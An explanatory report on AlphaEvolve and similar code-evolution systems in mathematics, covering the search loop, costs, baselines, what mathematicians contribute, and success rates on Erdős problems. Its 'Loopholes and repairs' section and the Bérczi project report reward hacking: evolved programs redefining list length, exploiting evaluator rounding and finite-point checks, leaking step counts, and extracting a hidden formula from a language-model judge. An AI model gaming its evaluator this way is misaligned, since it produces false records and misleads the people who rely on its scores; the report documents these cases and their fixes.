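AlphaEvolve's results are much easier to check than o3's FrontierMath score, because Google DeepMind publishes the mathematical objects the system finds. But outsiders can't see how much searching each object took. *EvoX* (2026), which presents a rival system, points out that AlphaEvolve's iteration budget is not public. Most of the available detail comes from two papers by AlphaEvolve's developers and their collaborators. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) introduced the system. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), which Tao co-wrote, tried it on 67 problems and included some experiments on cost.

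### The loop

A user begins by describing the problem in ordinary language and supplying a program that solves it badly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes the starting program as typically naive, and it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The user also writes the evaluator. If the goal is to find a large graph with some property, the evaluator runs the program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

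1. It takes a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, the problem statement and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as passages of code to find and new passages to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
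5. The program goes into the database with its score, and the better programs become parents in later rounds.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, to generate many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. According to Novikov and colleagues, thousands of model calls are enough for a run, whereas FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, used millions. The system can also spend around 100 hours of computation scoring a single program.

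Systems that write olympiad proofs use a similar loop, but their verifiers mostly decide whether a proof is acceptable. AlphaEvolve's evaluator returns a number, so a program that improves slightly on its parent gets a better score even if it is still far from the record. For the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central one, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of balls and scored how much they overlapped. Counting the correctly placed balls would have given much less guidance about which near misses to pursue.

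### Evolving a search instead of an object

Model calls are slow compared with ordinary computation. A conventional program searching for a good graph can add or remove an edge and recompute the score millions of times. If each model call produced only one graph, AlphaEvolve would test far fewer candidates for the same money. That approach can still work when the best object has a short description, but many good objects don't have one. When one does, a model may write a simple program that produces it, while a search through individual candidates would take very long to find it.

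Georgiev and colleagues' solution is search mode, which they used whenever they wanted a good object and didn't need to understand how the program had found it. In this mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the object. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One model call can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. At 100 seconds per program, 1,000 model calls lead to about 28 hours of processor time. Output tokens are a reasonable measure of test-time compute for a written proof, but counting only tokens here would leave out that processor time.

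Each new program also starts from the best object found so far, so the system evolves procedures for improving an existing solution. Programs that make broad, exploratory changes tend to do well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments do well later. The final object is often the work of several programs in sequence, so running only the last one from a random start might not give the same result.

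Georgiev and colleagues arrived at search mode after their first experiment gave poor results. In that experiment, each model call suggested a single function, and they had the evaluator also try thousands of simple transformations of it. This imposed their own search method on the system.

AlphaEvolve also ran in a generalizer mode, in which a program has to produce a good object for every size of the problem and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. This is harder, but a successful program can suggest a general formula that mathematicians can try to prove.

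### An example from start to finish

One of the 67 problems concerns autocorrelation, and a version of it has a simple interpretation. Choose a probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, draw two numbers from it independently, and add them. The sum has its own distribution, which has a highest point. How low can the highest point be? If f is the original distribution, scaled in any way, the quantity to minimise is

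max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)²

and the problem is to find its smallest possible value, C. Mathematicians care about C because it is related to the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

Every choice of f gives an upper bound on C. Spreading the probability evenly gives a bound of 2. The function f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2), which is concentrated near one end of the interval, gives π/2, or about 1.571. Mathematicians once conjectured that this was the best possible bound.

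A computer can't search through all functions, so researchers divide the interval into n equal parts and make f constant on each. If the heights of the steps are a₁, …, aₙ, the quantity becomes

2n × (the largest total of aᵢaⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k, for any k) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)²

Two steps of equal height give 2 again. With heights of 2 and 1, the totals for k = 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 4 and 1, so the result is 4 × 4/9, or about 1.78. Ten steps are enough to beat π/2. The evaluator only has to run an evolved search for its allotted time and calculate this ratio from the heights it returns. AlphaEvolve maximises scores by convention, so the evaluator can return the ratio with a minus sign.

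Before AlphaEvolve, the best upper bound was 1.50992. Researchers obtained it with step functions and a Newton-type method, which picks a promising direction in which to change the steps' heights, then moves the best distance in that direction. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053 in the white paper. Georgiev and colleagues report that after they told the system about the Newton-type method, it produced search programs that lowered the bound to 1.5032.

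The total improvement is about 0.4%, which closes roughly 3% of the gap to the best lower bound, 1.28. Georgiev and colleagues report that another researcher, Damek Davis, tried a range of optimisation methods and couldn't improve on the result. They take this as a sign of how much effort AlphaEvolve saves. The best functions are extremely irregular, which makes them hard to find with ordinary methods. But part of the method behind the new record came from the previous record-holders, so these results don't show how far AlphaEvolve would have got without it.

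A related problem, where the aim is to raise a lower bound, shows how much a longer run can matter. A quick AlphaEvolve experiment raised the bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which use the slope of the score to decide how to change the function. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues restarted their experiment. Within a few hours AlphaEvolve was also using gradient-based methods, and several hours later it reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The first result badly understated what the system could do, but reaching 0.961 took a second, much longer run.

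### Threads, models and dollars

Georgiev and colleagues used the first autocorrelation problem to test how the number of parallel threads affects AlphaEvolve's search. They averaged 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. With 20 threads, the system consistently beat the old record much sooner than with 2. The threads share their best constructions, but each makes its own model calls, so doubling the number of threads roughly doubles the rate of calls. The faster runs also needed more calls in total. Georgiev and colleagues describe the results as noisy but recommend many threads for quick exploration and fewer threads over a longer period to save money.

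This trade-off is less favourable than the one for independent proof attempts, where 300 attempts cost the same whether they run at once or one after another. In AlphaEvolve, later programs build on earlier ones, so a thread that starts a model call while others are still running can't build on the programs those calls produce.

The second experiment compared 50 runs using a cheap language model with 20 using an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to get equally good results. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap runs would have cost about 7% to 13% as much. The most economical way to beat the old record was to run the cheapest model many times, which cost a few dollars in total for model calls.

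That price covers beating 1.50992 but not reaching 1.5032, and it leaves out processor time and the work of setting up the problem. Georgiev and colleagues also knew by then which set-up worked. The few dollars are therefore closer to the cost of repeating the discovery than to the cost of making it the first time.

The cheap model did worse on harder problems. One was to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, which is a set of points in a finite space such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones, perhaps because a weaker model suggests different approaches. Nvidia's olympiad system also benefited from variety, since two versions of the same model solved different problems.

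### Results on the 67 problems

The white paper reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 problems and beat it on about 20%, which leaves about 5% where it fell short. Many of the matched constructions were probably already the best possible.

Georgiev and colleagues included both solved and unsolved problems in the larger collection, and set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly. Such reporting is unusual in AI mathematics, and it lets readers compare the number of successes with the number of attempts. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and failed to match it in some. The table gives examples. Lower values are better for bounds marked "at most", and higher values are better for those marked "at least".

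| Quantity | Previous bound | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation constant | At most 1.50992 | At most 1.5032 |
| The same, allowing negative functions | At most 1.4993 | At most 1.4688 |
| Second autocorrelation constant | At least 0.88922 | At least 0.961 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | At most 0.380927 | At most 0.380924 |
| Difference bases | At most 2.6571 | At most 2.6390 |
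| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | At least 592 | At least 593 |
| Constant for the minimum of an autocorrelation | At least 0.37 | No valid improvement |

The improvements vary greatly in size. The one for the minimum overlap problem is in the sixth decimal place, while the second autocorrelation bound rose by 8%. The last row is the early experiment without search mode, in which the system exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. For difference bases, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to some limit, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the old bound until the mathematicians gave it code for a known construction.

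Success at one size of a problem also didn't guarantee a general method. In a problem about overlapping triangles, AlphaEvolve took 5 to 10 rounds, or one to two hours, to find arrangements of particular numbers of triangles with a smaller total area than a well-known construction. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that would work for any number of triangles, its first proposals were worse than the known construction, especially for large numbers.

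Nearly all of these results also bound the true value from only one side. AlphaEvolve showed that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but the best proven upper bound is 868. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding constructions that were within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had had time to find. They consider it probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas, and they concede that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They see its main advantage as the short setup time, usually no more than a few hours per problem, which lets a small team work through dozens.

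### Matrix multiplication

The white paper's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

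AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The 2% saving compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix, so the number of multiplications needed for two n×n matrices grows like n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes in total.

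The developers sometimes added their own ideas to the code, so the search for these methods was more specialised than the short description of the loop suggests. Such records also don't last long. Georgiev and colleagues note that further work had already improved some of the white paper's results, including the two autocorrelation bounds, by the time they published their own.

### The same budget without evolution

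In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared evolution with two simpler methods on nine problems from the white paper. They couldn't test AlphaEvolve because its code is closed, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models with a budget of $20 per problem.

The first alternative was plain sampling, in which the model writes up to 2,000 programs independently and the best one is taken as the result. The second, sequential sampling, starts with 20 independent programs. In each later generation, the model sees three programs chosen at random from the previous generation, with their scores, and writes new ones. After ten generations the process starts again. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model, although doing so is the central idea of evolutionary search.

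| Problem (better direction) | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.519 | 1.535 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8795 | 0.8739 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3812 | 0.3811 |
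| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1178 | 1.1237 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 | 0.0334 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 | 2.632 |

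Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain sampling did so on four. Both methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. These results suggest that choosing parents by their scores adds little beyond having a model write many programs and see some of its earlier ones.

All three methods did worse than AlphaEvolve, which beat the earlier record on all nine problems in the table. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each did so on four, and plain sampling on two. The selection favours AlphaEvolve, because it had already succeeded on all nine problems. It also probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Still, its kissing-number result is so far ahead (593 compared with 438) that a low-budget search from scratch clearly can't replace whatever the developers did.

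Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could have decided some of the close results. Their conclusion that pipelines matter little also conflicts somewhat with *CodeEvolve* (2025), in which the open-source system of that name beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. CodeEvolve's developers had an incentive to find settings that suited it, but the result suggests that some evolutionary designs are better than others. CodeEvolve also reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and EvoX reports the same on five of seven. Nobody can use these results to compare efficiency without knowing AlphaEvolve's budget.

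How people define the search space can matter more than any of this. For the uncertainty inequality, all three methods stopped at 0.3521, the same value as AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the programs could use a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. That gain is about 20 times the original improvement from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

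### Conventional optimisation

Another way to test AlphaEvolve is to leave out the language model. Mathematicians can often write a packing problem as equations and inequalities and give it to a solver, a general-purpose optimisation program. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* with two existing solvers, FICO Xpress and SCIP. One of the problems was to place 32 circles of any size in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The only constraints needed are that every circle stays inside the square, that no two overlap, and that the total area stays within an upper limit.

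The solvers reached 2.93957, improving on AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. A typical run took about four hours on a single processor thread, with up to 5,000 seconds of quick searches from random starting points followed by up to 10,000 seconds of full optimisation. Berthold and colleagues combined the best results from several solver settings. They were surprised that standard tools could still improve the result on such a well-studied problem.

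This shows that a record set by AlphaEvolve isn't evidence that the problem needed a language model. It doesn't show that solvers are better in general. Berthold and colleagues are specialists in optimisation, two of the five work for the company that sells Xpress, and packing suits their methods. The comparison also doesn't control for compute, because the amount AlphaEvolve used is unknown.

The two approaches overlap, because evolved programs often call conventional optimisers. On circle packing, EvoX produced a program that starts from a hexagonal arrangement and refines it with sequential least-squares programming, a standard method. Berthold and colleagues note that OpenEvolve arrived at the same method. In such cases the language model contributes the choice of optimiser and a good starting arrangement, and established software does most of the numerical computation.

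### What the edits change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four open-source systems, including ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and EvoX. Each run had 100 rounds, and six of the 16 tasks were from mathematics. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels mostly matched a human's on a sample of 200.

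The most common type of edit was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numerical settings such as a step size or the number of restarts. Edits that changed the program's overall structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Adding an outside software library seemed to help most, though this was the one label on which the model and the human didn't agree well. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

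Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the later progress was just tuning. They took programs from the middle of mathematics runs, kept their structure fixed, and used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, to adjust the numerical settings with only 24 calls to the evaluator. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the end of the run, 13 were at least as good as the best program that evolution eventually found. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from partway through the run gave 0.886.

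Tuning alone can't account for the whole gain, because the evolutionary search had already found the structure of these programs. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the exact prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. Much of a breakthrough therefore seems to depend on what the prompt contains by then, including the earlier programs. The evolutionary scaffold probably contributes most while it is still assembling that material. Later in a run, a few dozen evaluations by a standard tuner could often replace the scaffold, at least for the kinds of mathematical problem in these tests.

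## What mathematicians contribute to AlphaEvolve's results

AlphaEvolve can't search until someone turns a mathematical question into a program that scores answers. People also decide what advice to put in the prompt, when to stop a run and whether a high score means anything. Most announcements leave this work out, but the mathematicians who used the system have described much of it.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

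*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction in which Google DeepMind staff helped set up a first research question. They could then run as many experiments as they liked, and together they ran more than 2,300, or about 210 each. The researchers logged the settings of every experiment and interviewed participants after three or four weeks. Two researchers then separately labelled the recurring themes in the interviews and messages, and discussed any differences.

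Users typed a description of the problem into the interface, and a language model wrote the starting program, the evaluator and code for drawing the results. They could test this code quickly before starting a search that might run for days. Most participants typed only a short description and expected to correct what came back. One said they "would have never really gotten anywhere" if they had had to write the code themselves.

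Participants usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. A typical user's records show a series of short runs with changes in between, followed by runs lasting several days. Some changes gave partial credit for near misses or raised the penalty for breaking a condition, while others added a second measure to expose invalid answers. Participants judged runs mostly by the score chart and pictures of the constructions, because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long. Some let a successful run continue in case it found a simpler solution.

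All eight authors work at Google DeepMind, and several of them helped build AlphaEvolve. The participants could message the developers throughout and had no strict limit on computation, so their experience shows what mathematicians can do with expert support and ample computation. The study had no comparison group, and the paper describes its evidence that its assistance tools work as limited. The participants published several papers, but the study doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments contributed to a new result. Its account of what users did is more reliable because it is based on logs of their experiments.

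### Giving credit for near misses

One participant wanted to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is the higher-dimensional counterpart of a straight line across a page. The search stalled, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team explained that the score gave it too little guidance. Once the search had found the easy solutions, nothing in the score indicated whether an attempt with one fewer hyperplane had nearly worked.

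The mathematician suggested fractional scores, so that 5.1 would mean a solution with six hyperplanes that was close to working with five, but worried that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The developer proposed a high penalty for missed edges, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. The new score needed both the mathematician's knowledge of the problem and the developer's knowledge of the search.

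Georgiev and colleagues faced the same choice when they asked AlphaEvolve to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each one touches all the others. They could have counted the cylinders that touched, but an arrangement with tiny gaps would then score no better than one with huge gaps. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their central axes are a distance of 2 apart, so the evaluator instead calculated

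loss = sum over all pairs of (2 − distance between the axes)²

A loss of zero means that every pair of cylinders touches, and any small movement in the right direction lowers the loss. This reportedly made the search faster and more successful, but no comparison figures are given. For seven cylinders, the loss fell to about 10⁻²³ within two hours, close enough to zero that mathematicians could try to prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Others had already proved that seven cylinders can all touch each other. With eight, AlphaEvolve never got below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum but doesn't prove it.

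This score also needed a safeguard, because two nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where rounding errors might make a false contact look real. The mathematicians had the evaluator check that all contacts fell inside a cube with sides of length 100.

### Loopholes and repairs

A participant in the Google DeepMind study found that one evolved program had created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The developers had collected common tricks of this kind, and a language model checked each new set-up for flaws that would allow them. It caught many before the search began, but reward hacking remained common during the runs. One user said "it was cheating" in many of the runs that seemed to be going well.

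Some loopholes come from the mathematics rather than the code. An evaluator can test a condition only at a finite number of points, so a search can find answers that meet the condition at those points but not between them. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this when they asked AlphaEvolve to rediscover a known result about the fewest triangles a large graph can contain, given the proportion of possible edges it has. The system had to propose 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave better scores for a smaller area under the lines.

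The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, and got an area smaller than the true minimum. Every graph was valid, but the lines between the points included triangle densities that no graph can achieve.

The mathematicians repaired the score by replacing the connecting lines with a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right. The area under all these lines can't be smaller than the true area, because removing edges can't raise the minimum triangle density and adding them raises it by at most three times the increase in edge density. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

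The mathematicians noticed the error quickly because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, the same impossible score could have looked like a new record. In their first autocorrelation experiment, the evaluator's numerical integration was at fault, so they proposed allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes. This restriction had worked on related problems, but they did not report rerunning the experiment.

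More careful checking usually takes longer. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded its numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass around a corridor's corners, ordinary geometry software was too slow and accumulated errors, so they represented the object as a cloud of points. They moved it in tiny steps and counted only the parts that certainly stayed inside the corridor. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. They estimated the volumes of two earlier candidates at about 1.74 and 1.77.

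A language model is an especially weak evaluator. In one game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap model that had its formula. The programs evolved to ask questions that led the model to reveal the formula, for example by repeating it while discussing whether the function was periodic. The mathematicians then accepted only "yes" or "no" as an answer, which closed the loophole, but the model's answers were still often wrong.

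### A score for an unsolved problem in geometry

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a project where most of the work was deciding what counts as better, which is fairly clear in a packing problem. The Google DeepMind study lists the paper among those that resulted from its participants' experiments.

The project concerns singularities, points where a shape defined by equations crosses itself or has a sharp tip. Mathematicians remove them by repeatedly "blowing up" parts of the shape, which replaces a bad point with a set of directions through it. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling until no singularities remain. Such functions exist for ordinary number systems. In positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself a certain number of times gives 0, the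 usual measures can stay the same or rise. The problem is still open there in four or more dimensions.

Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and asked AlphaEvolve to find a ranking function for it from 26 numerical measures. The project took about eleven experiments, each lasting three hours to two days. He writes that the most time-consuming part was repeatedly revising the test cases, measures, penalties and stopping rules until they matched the mathematical goal.

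Several of these revisions changed what the system was searching for. At first the rank had to fall at every step, which proved too strict and encouraged fragile rules that overfitted the test cases. Bérczi relaxed this so that the rank only had to reach a new low at least once in every five steps. In early runs, some ranking functions used information that effectively revealed how many steps had passed, so they could always produce a falling number without measuring the singularity. He restricted the inputs and added a test that identical inputs gave identical outputs.

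He also made the test set harder whenever a function passed too easily. One function had no violations on 71 singularities, but he then found a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on it. He expanded the set to 100 difficult cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed them all.

The project led to two conjectures but no proof that the real process ends. The simulator keeps the exponents in each equation and discards the coefficients, so even a perfect score applies only to a simplified model. Bérczi chose the measures and decided what a perfect score should mean. Language models wrote much of the evaluation code, which he checked and edited.

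### What a hint can change

The search for small Nikodym sets is the clearest test of mathematicians' advice. AlphaEvolve had needed an expensive language model to find the most elaborate constructions there. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew a construction of size q² − q^(3/2), to within a constant multiple of q log q.

Without a hint, AlphaEvolve only found sets smaller than the whole plane by some multiple of q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment, telling the system that a construction of the known size was possible but not how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets of size q² − c·q^(3/2), where c is a small constant, and eventually found several different constructions as good as the known one.

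For q = 101² = 10,201, the plane has about 104 million points, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, and q log q is about 94,000. Ignoring constants, the hinted construction can omit about 11 times as many points as the unhinted one.

This is close to a controlled comparison, because the hint was the only reported change. But Georgiev and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each version, so chance may have played a part. The better construction was also in the literature, and the hint may have led the language model to recall it. Nobody can give this kind of hint with certainty for an open problem.

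A mathematician's informed guess may still help AlphaEvolve. On a 64×64 grid, earlier researchers had found 110 points with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The pattern on smaller grids suggested that 112 was possible, but they tried for many months without finding such a set. Georgiev and colleagues, whose team included one of those researchers, told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably almost symmetric, perhaps around an off-centre point, with most points near the edges. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points after a few days. The team reports no run without this advice, so it is unclear how much the advice contributed.

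Advice doesn't always lead AlphaEvolve to the answer. For one constant in mathematical analysis, whose value is about 1.5675, the system's general constructions stopped at 1.5. With hints based on a published construction, it reached about 1.533, using what were essentially variations on the hints. Georgiev and colleagues describe this as typical, since the system tends to get as much as it can out of the advice without changing the basic idea.

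They also report that subject experts "always" got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. This is plausible given the effect of hints, but it isn't a controlled comparison. They give no scores for experts and non-experts on the same problems, and experts may have chosen more suitable problems or kept trying for longer. Separating these effects would require giving both groups the same problems, number of runs and amount of computation.

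Experts can also be wrong. In a problem about polynomials, the mathematicians thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made an inequality true, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm their answer. The search indicated that more pairs worked. When they examined the polynomials it found, they realised they had overlooked the effect of requiring the zeros to add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

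### From Kakeya constructions to proofs

A Kakeya set in a finite space contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is again to make it small. Georgiev and colleagues wanted constructions that worked for infinitely many primes p, so they used generalizer mode. A good score on many primes doesn't prove that a construction always works, so they passed promising programs to Deep Think and asked it for a formula and a proof.

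In three dimensions, one construction gave a set of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points, which anyone can confirm by building the set and counting. The mathematicians compared Deep Think's formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. Agreement made the proof more credible, but a correct formula can come with a flawed argument. In one case they therefore had AlphaProof turn the written proof into Lean.

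The Lean step worked only because the proof, though long, was elementary and relied on results already in Lean's mathematical library. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate size, which the mathematicians couldn't compare with exact counts. They had to check the proof by hand, and did so again in five dimensions.

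| Dimension | Source of construction | Source of proof | How people gained confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | AlphaEvolve | Deep Think | Compared exact sizes for several primes; in one case, AlphaProof produced a Lean proof |
| 4 | AlphaEvolve | Deep Think | Checked the proof by hand |
| 5 | AlphaEvolve | Deep Think | Checked the proof by hand |

The new sets were only slightly smaller than known ones. The two largest terms in their size matched the best earlier results, and the improvements were in smaller terms that the earlier work had not focused on. The four-dimensional construction was very similar to a published one. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the language model may have seen it in training.

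For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, people contributed more of the mathematics. AlphaEvolve produced a construction from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added a probabilistic argument, and got a better result than either AlphaEvolve's construction or the previous record. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

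### A few hours or many months

Georgiev and colleagues estimate that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. For the ring loading problem, from communication network design, they estimate that the effort took hours instead of weeks, but a colleague had suggested the problem and supplied the scoring code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that Google DeepMind's in-house experts spent "many months" learning how to frame problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them.

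These estimates measure different things. The few hours are the average time needed to prepare one more problem, in a project run by people who were learning the system as they went. The many months were spent finding out which kinds of setup are effective. For example, the experts learned to use search mode for the kissing problem instead of asking directly for an arrangement of balls. Georgiev and colleagues say that their prompts improved with practice, and they blame inexperience for the failure of their first experiment.

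If preparation took three hours per problem, their 67 problems would have needed about 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. Learning how to use AlphaEvolve in general could easily have taken longer than that. Later users don't have to repeat all of this learning, because the developers wrote many of the lessons into the instructions for the model that sets up experiments. The 11 outside mathematicians started with those lessons built into the interface.

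Preparation time also leaves out the revisions after the first run, which were a large part of Bérczi's project because he found a flaw in the test after each result. A few hours is a reasonable estimate for a familiar problem with an obvious score, but much too low for a question where the mathematician still has to work out what to measure.

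## How many open problems are tried for each one solved

Georgiev and colleagues reported all 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve, but developers rarely do this for open problems that need a proof. Four efforts from 2026 did publish the number of problems tried, reporting success rates from under 1% to about 9%. Three of the four used problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these problems on a website and marks each as open or solved.

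### What "open" means on a list

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom objected right away. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

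The count of newly solved problems therefore fell from ten to zero without anyone finding an error in a proof. GPT-5 was still useful, because old solutions can be hard to find when papers are scattered or use different terms. But a claim to have solved an open problem needs a literature search as well as a correct proof, and the search is never conclusive, since an old solution may turn up later.

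*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone, describes several such checks, none of which Lean can do. An AI system called Aristotle had written a proof in Lean, but the website's statement of the problem was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant, so a valid proof of one reading might not have answered his question. The paper adds that some people wrongly believed the second AI output relied on a mathematician's observation, until Tao vouched that the AI had worked autonomously. A contributor called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none for this one.

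### Aletheia's 700 conjectures

Google DeepMind went through the list more systematically with Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the researchers started with 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. AI screening narrowed these down, and human experts evaluated the remaining candidates. They classed 13 of the 700 as addressed. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and Aletheia had autonomously produced seemingly new solutions to the other five.

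That is one new solution for every 140 conjectures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four autonomous solutions, or one in 175. The two surveys may define "new" or "autonomous" differently. By either count, Google DeepMind would have falsely claimed most of the 13 as discoveries if it had treated the website's "open" label as proof of novelty, as OpenAI's researchers had.

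A low success rate also makes work for experts, who have to reject the wrong proofs that pass screening, check that the right ones answer the intended question, and search the literature. The published total of five is what remained after this filtering.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind researchers reported a higher rate with another system, AlphaProof Nexus. The Indian Express's *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that the system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or one in 39. The two systems were tried on different sets of problems, so the rates don't show that AlphaProof Nexus is several times better than Aletheia. A developer that leaves out the problems least suited to its system will get a higher rate.

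### Epoch's fixed list

A community wiki tracks AI activity on the Erdős problems, but anyone can try a problem and not report a failure. Epoch AI complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that AI companies had produced the most impressive results while disclosing little about the experiments behind them. It therefore built a test with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and public code.

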